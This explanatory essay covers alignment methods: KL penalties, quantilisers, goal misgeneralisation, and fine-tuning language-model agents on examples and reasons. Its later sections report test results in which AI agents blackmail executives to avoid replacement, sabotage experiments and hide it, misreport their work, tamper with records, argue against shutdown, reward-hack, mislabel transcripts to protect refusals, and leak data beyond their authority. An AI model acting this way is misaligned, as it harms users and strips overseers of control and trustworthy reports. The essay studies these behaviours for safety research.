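The change is abrupt. The probability passes one half when the extra reward equals β·ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. A large β keeps the plate safe but also suppresses improvements. Suppose the demonstrator uses a better way of stacking plates 1% of the time, and it earns five points more reward than the usual way. The robot would use the better way 60% of the time with β at 1, but only 11% of the time with β at 2. Designers who don't know how wrong their reward is, or where it is wrong, have no good way to choose β.

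Jelley and colleagues tried a KL penalty and found it unnecessary. They trained only the last layer of their network, which probably limited how far the policy could move, and their reward suited the task well.

### An anchor that is only an imitation

In the plate example, a real waiter might never push a plate off the table on purpose. The cloned network gives that action a probability of one in a million because it was trained on too few demonstrations to rule it out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference undermines the whole method.

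Cloning trains the network to give high probability to what the demonstrator does. The loss hardly changes if the network also gives a one-in-a-million probability to an action the demonstrator never takes. But if reinforcement learning then makes the robot take that action even occasionally, its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. The penalty can still be small, because it measures only the robot's divergence from the cloned network.

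Cohen and colleagues show how bad this can get with an idealised imitator. It treats every computer program as a possible model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight, in proportion to 2^(−length in bits). The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrator well so far.
2. Add a rule to it: once a certain event has happened, choose actions that bring near-maximal reward.
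3. If the event has never happened, the old and new programs have made identical predictions, so no demonstration counts against the new one.
4. If the rule takes Δ extra bits, the new program has 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one.
5. When the event does happen, the imitator therefore gives at least about that much weight to the reward-maximising policy. An agent can switch to this policy for a divergence of about Δ bits.

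If the rule is 20 bits long, the weight is again about one in a million, and the switch incurs a one-time penalty of about 14 nats. The agent can then maximise reward for the rest of its life, even if the demonstrator would never have behaved that way. The rule is short when both the event and the reward function are simple to describe, though its length also depends on a number computed from the agent's history.

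More demonstrations barely help, because they only remove events that have already happened from the set of unprecedented ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A kitchen robot with ten years of recordings could still encounter a burning pan for the first time, or an evening with a blue lamp on the table.

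No one can build this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the total divergence from the original model over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), instead of penalising it. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher also moved towards silence, but less completely.

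When another language model compared the transcripts, it preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat one 85% of the time and to the 20-nat one 89% of the time. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an event with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks with silence, so the model probably overestimated how often people behave this way. When the conversation was made longer with the same total limit, silence became as common or more common, even though the divergence per token fell.

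The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that training can produce a simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out, even under a fairly tight limit. But silence happens to be simple, so the result doesn't show that reward-maximising policies usually are, which the theory also requires. The result also comes from three runs with the larger limit and three with the smaller, after the researchers discarded a fourth that had learned too little.

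As a remedy, they propose anchoring the agent to the imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2021, which asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. As long as the true demonstrator is among those models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the former also limits the latter and rules out actions the demonstrator would never take. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large network.

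### Quantilisers

Another approach limits how much more likely the agent can be to take any action than the demonstrator was. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, which Jessica Taylor had proposed as a safer alternative to maximising. A quantiliser ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by reward, keeps the best fraction q of the probability, and samples from that portion. With q at 0.01, it acts as the demonstrator does on the best 1% of occasions, measured by reward.

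Every action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, apart from one at the cut-off that it may keep in part, and the rest drop to zero. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then:

Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a)·c(a)

With q at 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the demonstrator's, however wrong the reward is. The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful. The plate that goes over the edge once in a million of the demonstrator's decisions would go over at most once in 10,000, compared with once in 46 under the KL penalty with β at 1. The post *When to use quantilization* explains that for any cap on how much an action's probability can rise, quantilising gets the most reward.

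*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that the KL penalty and quantilisation are closely related through Rényi divergences, a family of measures with a parameter α. Penalising the divergence with α = 1, which is the KL divergence, gives the exponential formula, and as α tends to infinity the best policy becomes a quantiliser. The KL penalty depends on the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities, so it can let a rare action become many times more likely, whereas a quantiliser limits the largest ratio for any action.

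Jelley and colleagues in effect approximated a quantiliser with q at 0.2 when they cloned the best 20% of their agent's runs. The cloning could make any kind of run at most about five times as common, but the reinforcement learning that followed had no such limit.

The bound is only useful if the demonstrator's expected harm is small enough to be acceptable after it is multiplied by 1/q. The robot in the earlier example, which starts a house fire once in a million runs, loses 100 points per run on average, so a quantiliser based on it with q at 0.01 could lose an average of 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how designers would estimate its expected error or choose an acceptable risk. If the distribution comes from cloning, the bound is relative to the cloned network, which may do things the demonstrator never would.

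Long tasks also weaken the bound. If a robot quantilises each step separately, a sequence of H steps can become (1/q)^H times as likely. For ten steps with q at 0.1, that is a factor of ten billion. Ranking whole runs keeps the factor at 1/q, but the best 1% of runs are hard to find when there are too many to list. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to problems with many steps and includes a polynomial-time algorithm, though only for a finite number of states.

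### Rewards that fit more than one goal

Reinforcement learning can produce the wrong behaviour even when the reward is right, because several goals may fit everything that happened in training. Cloning can produce the wrong behaviour for the same reason.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities but used them for a different goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

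Getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward on every training level. Demonstrations from those levels wouldn't have helped, because a person who wanted the coin would also have run to the right. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. But 2% of a large training set is still a lot of levels, and the designers had to know to vary the coin's position.

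When training has several stages, their order can also affect the outcome. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then retrained copies of each on a second object, producing 96 more agents. They then tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, using every pairing of 24 kinds of object, and recorded which one each agent went to.

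Training never rewarded the agents for choosing between two objects, but they chose fairly consistently. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would prefer in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage, agents were still attracted to features of the first object, even when the second object didn't share them.

When the two objects did share a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and its preference for the new feature was much weaker than it would otherwise have been. For example, an agent that learned to find red crosses and then red diamonds could get the maximum score in the second stage largely by continuing to look for red, and would learn less about diamonds. Swapping the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

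Brown and Young's results show that agents can earn high reward in the last stage of training with different goals left over from the first. They don't show how far cloned behaviour would persist in a robot or a language model, because both stages used reinforcement learning and the agents were small networks in toy mazes. A robot that has learned from recordings to keep its arm away from people might keep doing so after it is trained to clear tables faster, or it might keep an accidental habit that fit the recordings equally well.

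## Fine-tuning language-model agents on examples and on reasons

Language-model agents, which read email, write code and run programs for their users, also go through several stages of training:

1. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to predict the next token in example conversations that show how an assistant should respond.
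3. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise the behaviour-cloning loss, but they have different demonstrators. The demonstrators in pretraining are everybody who has published text, including novelists who wrote about computers that kill people. Fine-tuning uses examples of what the assistant should say, written by people or trusted models. Pretraining usually uses trillions of tokens, while a fine-tuning set may have only a few million.

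If the fine-tuning examples don't cover a situation, the model's behaviour there depends largely on what it learned in pretraining. Suppose a pretrained model continues stories about an office AI as if the AI were one of two characters. The careful character never threatens anyone, and the schemer blackmails people who try to shut it down. The model gives the careful character a probability of 60%. Fine-tuning then adds 100,000 conversations about recipes and spreadsheets, which both characters would handle in the same way. By Bayes' rule:

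new odds = old odds × P(examples | careful) / P(examples | schemer)

Both characters are equally likely to produce the examples, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of the careful character stays at 60%. But if the assistant explains in one example why it wouldn't threaten a colleague, and the careful character is five times as likely as the other to write that explanation, the odds rise from 1.5 to 7.5, a probability of 88%. A second example of the same kind raises it to 97%.

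Anthropic researchers explain some results from the company's Claude models in similar terms, although a neural network isn't a list of characters and training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic and its collaborators tested models from several companies as email agents in fictional firms. In one scenario, the agent reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it. Many models threatened to reveal the affair, in up to 96% of runs.

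Models that behave well in conversation can thus behave badly as agents. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that we should expect this because agents have different inputs, more possible actions, longer interactions and extra software that guides their planning. A chat question might describe a dilemma in one paragraph and ask the model whether it would copy itself to avoid retirement. An agent might have to infer the same dilemma from an email about a software update, found among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, with no list of answers to choose from. They conclude that training on short text responses is unlikely to make agents behave well, though they call the evidence preliminary.

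Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why the Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. They now mostly blame a gap in the safety training, rather than some part of the training that accidentally rewarded blackmail. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, so it had little guidance on how to act when it controlled an email account. They think the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories do.

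Two experiments support this. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs before the usual fine-tuning. The stories were not written to resemble the tests, but the model misbehaved significantly less often than one given only the fine-tuning.

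### Examples that decline and examples that explain

To fill the gap, Kutasov and colleagues demonstrated the right action in similar scenarios. They had Claude invent tens of thousands of situations in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival system. They collected responses, used a language model to discard any in which the AI acted unethically, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest.

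They then measured how often the model took a misaligned action in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average for this training set and several others.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Declining the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
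| Declining, with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

All 10,000 transcripts showed the right action in situations much like the tests, but the rate at which the model gave in fell only from 22% to 15%, possibly because the transcripts contained little that the model didn't already do. If it would also have given in to 22% of the training scenarios, it already declined the other 78% without being taught, and the filter only removed the failures. In that case, learning to decline every time would lower the loss by −ln 0.78, or about 0.25, per transcript. Transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the improvement is less than 0.0001 per token, and most of the training signal concerns other things, such as word choice.

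To improve the responses, the researchers generated them with an added instruction. The most effective one told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. In the resulting transcripts the AI also declines, but it spends more time reasoning about why. In one, an AI considers falsifying performance data to avoid an unfair comparison. It works through its obligations, decides to say openly that the comparison is unfair, and looks for a proper channel to challenge it. Training on transcripts like this cut the rate to about 3%, and a set three times as large cut it to about 1%.

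In the most efficient training set, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives advice, so the AI itself faces no temptation. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defences act more freely without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to name a new limit. It asks why an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests quick automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

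Three million tokens of such advice did as well on the three tests as 85 million tokens of temptations. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the final rate as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%.) The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of situations. These results are evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, since training on conversations without tools changed what an agent did with tools.

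It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. Claude drafted each piece of advice with an instruction to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. It then rewrote the draft with the relevant section in view. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The unrewritten drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas and presumably gave reasons too, so the rewriting improved something more specific than the presence of an explanation.

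The advice is still demonstration data, because it shows the assistant writing the response its designers want. It differs from other demonstrations in how much of the demonstrator's thinking it contains. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating aligned behaviour is often insufficient, that teaching the underlying principles can work better, and that doing both seems to work best.

A test that resembles a model's training data can be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the invented temptations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on the temptations.

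### Teaching the principles through documents

Kutasov and colleagues next tried to change what the model had learned about AIs before it saw any example conversations. They trained it on documents Claude wrote to look like ordinary web text, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behaved well. The best large mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A collection of over 300 million tokens reduced it to 25% before any reinforcement learning, and the rate was still falling as they added documents.

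The stories gave reasons as well as actions, because a narrator can describe what a character is thinking. About 12,000 of them showed an AI handling criticism or setting boundaries in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents cut the rates of blackmail and other misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

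They also turned the documents into questions and answers, and found that the model learned the facts about its constitution better from the original documents. They suspect that training a model on an assistant's statements of facts the model hasn't learned may teach it to make things up, as happens when models learn from better-informed writers. After training on the documents, the model still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks. So it had learned a description of Claude without fully applying that description to its own behaviour.

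### Whether the lessons last

To check whether the benefits of this training would last through reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four copies of a smaller model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three also trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those trained on high-quality example responses as well. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The models trained on both documents and high-quality examples kept their advantage and improved further.

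This was an easy test of persistence, because the later rewards favoured the same kind of behaviour as the earlier training. It doesn't show what would happen after months of training on programming tasks, or under a reward that a model could earn by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent cheating if the rewards encourage it.

The results of reinforcement learning also depend on how varied the training situations are. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat tasks, the model improved faster on the three tests, even though the tools were useless for those tasks. The improvement was small but significant. The model may have learned that the rules for chats also apply when tools are available.

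Anthropic wrote the constitution, generated most of the data with its own models, trained those models and designed the tests. The researchers acknowledge that other companies might get different results, and that a score of zero doesn't rule out harmful actions outside the tests. A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

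### The same cheese, two different values

Researchers outside Anthropic can repeat some of this work on open models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, released the code for *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on documents that discuss its specification, the text that describes how it should behave.

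The researchers began with deliberately ambiguous demonstrations. In a set of conversations, an assistant says which cheeses it prefers, for instance cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like cheap, widely available things, because they like American things, or just because they like cream cheese. The researchers wrote two specifications, one that explained the preferences by affordability and one by American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

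The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The explanation in the documents determined which value each model learned. The examples also contributed, since a model trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

Li and colleagues then used the method on agents that could harm people to avoid being replaced, for example by leaking company data. Their specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were short and involved no tools. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions for two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open model.

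| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

In the second row, each example includes the reasoning that leads to the response. This resembles the first stage of deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains models to reason about its safety rules before they answer. Even examples without reasoning worked better than these if the model had first been trained on the documents.

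Li and colleagues tested whether more examples could replace the documents by varying the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many examples for a similar result. Qwen3 needed about one-sixtieth as many when the examples had no written reasoning, and about one-tenth as many when they did. These ratios leave out the work of writing the documents and training on them, so the overall reduction in work is smaller.

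With enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 almost never misbehaved in the tests, whether or not it had read the documents first. Both versions misbehaved so rarely that a harder test might still reveal a difference between them. The curve also comes from a single training run at each size. Still, it shows that in at least one case a large set of demonstrations can close the gap if the demonstrators write down their reasoning.

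The wording of a specification also affects behaviour. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that divided them into more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misaligned actions. Models given the bare list sometimes misused a safety rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5 this happened in 20% of cases, compared with 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. More rules can improve coverage, but explanations seem to make the rules harder to misapply.

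### What an irrelevant sentence can do

A much simpler experiment raises doubts about why reasons work. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026), de la Fuente and Conmy tried to teach a small Qwen model to put a box around every final answer. After training on mathematics problems with boxed answers, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other requests, such as those for gift ideas or technical instructions. The examples didn't show whether to box every answer or only mathematical ones, and the model mostly did the latter.

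The researchers then began every training response with a sentence saying "I always put my final answer in" a box, and the model boxed 94.5% of its answers to other questions. The sentence is barely a reason, since it doesn't explain the policy, but it does specify how widely the policy applies. It seems to work partly because the model writes the sentence and then acts consistently with it. The sentence didn't have to come first, as the model still boxed its answers when it appeared anywhere from first to fifth in the response. Even when the training loss excluded the boxed answers, so that the model never practised writing them, the rate was 97.4%.

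But when de la Fuente and Conmy replaced the sentence stating the policy with one that said only that the question was part of a larger set of problems, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers to other questions. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, still twice the rate for examples alone. The researchers have no explanation for this. An experimenter who compares examples with and without reasons, and has no irrelevant text as a control, can therefore credit the reasons with an effect that almost any extra sentence would have had. On these figures, stating the policy raised the rate by 84 points over examples alone, and the content of the sentence accounts for at least 32 of those points.

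The same paper tests a more realistic behaviour with a better control. The researchers trained a model to show concern for animals when giving advice on subjects such as food and pest control. In one version of the data, each response explained how the animals would be affected. In the other, each response made the same recommendation but gave ordinary practical reasons instead. The model trained on the first version showed more concern for animals in new situations and still answered programming questions normally. Both versions contained reasons, so the difference comes from the content of those reasons.

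Reasons can spread bad behaviour just as well. De la Fuente and Conmy trained another model to argue against being shut down, and it argued most strongly when its training responses explained at length why its continued operation mattered. If the designers' explanation is wrong, or a model learns the wrong lesson from it, the mistake may affect behaviour in more situations than a bad example would.

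### Narrow examples with broad effects

A model can infer a reason from examples even if its designers don't write one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security hole and didn't tell the user. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious advice and said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

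The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad misalignment disappeared. The picture of two characters would predict this, because a careful assistant would write flawed code for a security class but would hardly ever slip it to an unsuspecting programmer. Only the original examples are therefore evidence for a malicious character.

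Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also became more willing to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour. Ordinary safety training on chats repaired the model's behaviour in chats but, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out, not when it acted as an agent.

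These experiments show that a demonstration needs more than the right action, because a fine-tuned language model may also generalise from what the action suggests about the assistant's motives. Designers who checked only the code in each answer would see the same code in both of Betley's training sets. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on good responses reduced misalignment more when the prompt told the model to stop at nothing to reach its goals than when the same responses appeared without that prompt.

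### How later training erases a lesson

Further training on something else can remove a behaviour that took millions of tokens to teach. De la Fuente and Conmy started with two versions of Qwen3 released by Li and colleagues, one trained only on example conversations and the other trained on the documents before the conversations. They trained both further on harmless general questions, with answers generated by Qwen3. Nothing in this data encouraged blackmail or sabotage.

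Both models became more likely to misbehave again. At its worst point, the model trained on examples alone had lost 88% of its improvement, while the one trained on the documents had lost 39%. If the original training had cut misaligned actions from 50% to 10%, those losses would raise the rate to about 45% and 26%. The experiment used one training run per model, so another run could easily give different figures, but the gap between the models is large.

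This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that good behaviour survived reinforcement learning, because that reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, while the general questions neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour. Training changes shared parameters, so a behaviour can fade because nothing in the new data maintains it. The same process can also remove bad behaviour. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to bring a broadly misaligned model back to normal.

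De la Fuente and Conmy tested this kind of further training because the original fine-tuning, which taught Qwen3 to imitate responses written by Claude, had made Qwen3 worse at GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Their smaller experiments also showed this pattern. A model trained on responses that a stronger model had rewritten learned the intended behaviour more strongly than one trained on its own rewrites, but it lost more of its scientific ability.

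The best remedy was to mix Claude's responses showing the intended behaviour with Qwen3's own answers to general questions from the start. The model then recovered most of its science score and still rarely misbehaved. Adding Qwen3's answers afterwards restored the score but weakened the intended behaviour, and using another Claude model's answers to the general questions didn't restore the score at all. So the order of the examples and which model wrote them can both matter, even if every example is correct.

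### Does supervised training only memorise?

Some researchers see the weakness in supervised training itself. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed after training. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, the model navigated city streets using compass directions in training, and left and right in the test.

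On the text version of the street task, the model started at about 81% accuracy under the new rules. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 92%, whereas further supervised training reduced it to about 1%. The changes on the card game were smaller but in the same directions. Demonstrations were still useful in the paper's experiments, because the model needed some supervised training before reinforcement learning to produce answers that the reward program could read.

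The title claims more than the experiment can support. Every training example in the card game used the same rule for face cards, so a policy that ignored the rule and always counted a king as 10 would have fit the demonstrations perfectly and earned full reward in reinforcement learning. Neither kind of training required the model to read the rule, so such a requirement cannot explain the advantage of reinforcement learning.

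One likely source is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forgot more of their earlier skills the further their action probabilities moved on the new task. Reinforcement learning tended to stay close to the original model even without a KL penalty, because it works with responses the model already produces. That fits de la Fuente and Conmy's finding that a student loses less ability when it learns from its own writing. If the original model could already read the instructions, a method that changes it less is more likely to preserve that skill.

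In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Supervised models could follow new instructions if the instructions had varied during training. Including worked reasoning in the examples also helped with harder problems, such as a game with five cards. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), Hangzhan Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could restore much of what a model had lost in supervised training on the card game, unless the supervised training had gone too far.

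The critics have the better case. Chu and colleagues showed that long training on uniform examples can ruin a model's ability to follow new rules, which is a danger for anyone who hopes to specify behaviour with a large dataset. But supervised training on three million tokens of advice changed how Claude acted in situations quite unlike the examples. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same sets of prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. Reinforcement learning can also teach the wrong rule, as it did to the agent that ran past the coin. The variety of the examples and the amount of reasoning they contain seem to matter more than which method is used.

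### Failures in the summer of 2026

Newer models have largely stopped blackmailing people in the original tests, but they fail in other ways. Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures by placing models from six companies in simulated jobs. They refined each scenario until some model misbehaved, so the rates below show that a behaviour recurs and shouldn't be used to rank the companies. Each model had 20 runs per scenario unless noted otherwise.

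In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw its consent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, reported that all had gone well, and confessed only when its supervisor asked precise questions. Several other models also interfered without permission, but they nearly always told the team.

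In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In some runs, GPT-5.5 used the founder's laptop to warn investors on its own initiative. Lynch and colleagues consider that wrong too, because the agent should have refused to continue and done nothing more. In a scenario about a misleading safety claim, a few models leaked confidential information, each in at most three runs. In a separate run, Claude Opus 4.5 found its own messages blocked and helped a hesitant employee raise the matter outside the company.

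One experiment used models as judges. Each judge read a transcript in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to say whether the AI had complied. The correct answer was always no. When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When it was told that transcripts labelled compliant would be used this way instead, it was wrong 3.3% of the time. Under the original threat, but with an explicit option to decline, it still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

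Some judges wrote that the AI had refused, and then labelled it compliant to protect the refusal. They had apparently learned to value refusing harmful requests, and applied that value where the designers wanted an accurate report. Anthropic has used its reason-based training on every production model since Opus 4.5, but the experiment can't show whether the reasons generalised too far. The transcripts involved subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important, the experiment didn't include a Claude trained only on examples, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 may differ from rival models in many other ways. Lynch and colleagues don't blame the demonstration data for any of the four failures.

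On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

The model had also become better at finishing its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within limits and pushing through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Demonstrations could easily leave it unclear when an agent should do which. For example, a recording of someone getting past a failed login to finish a job shows persistence, but not whether the login was broken or meant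 to keep them out. It is unknown whether anything like that happened with GPT-6.1. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. None of these accounts explains what went wrong with GPT-6.1 or attributes it to the demonstrations.
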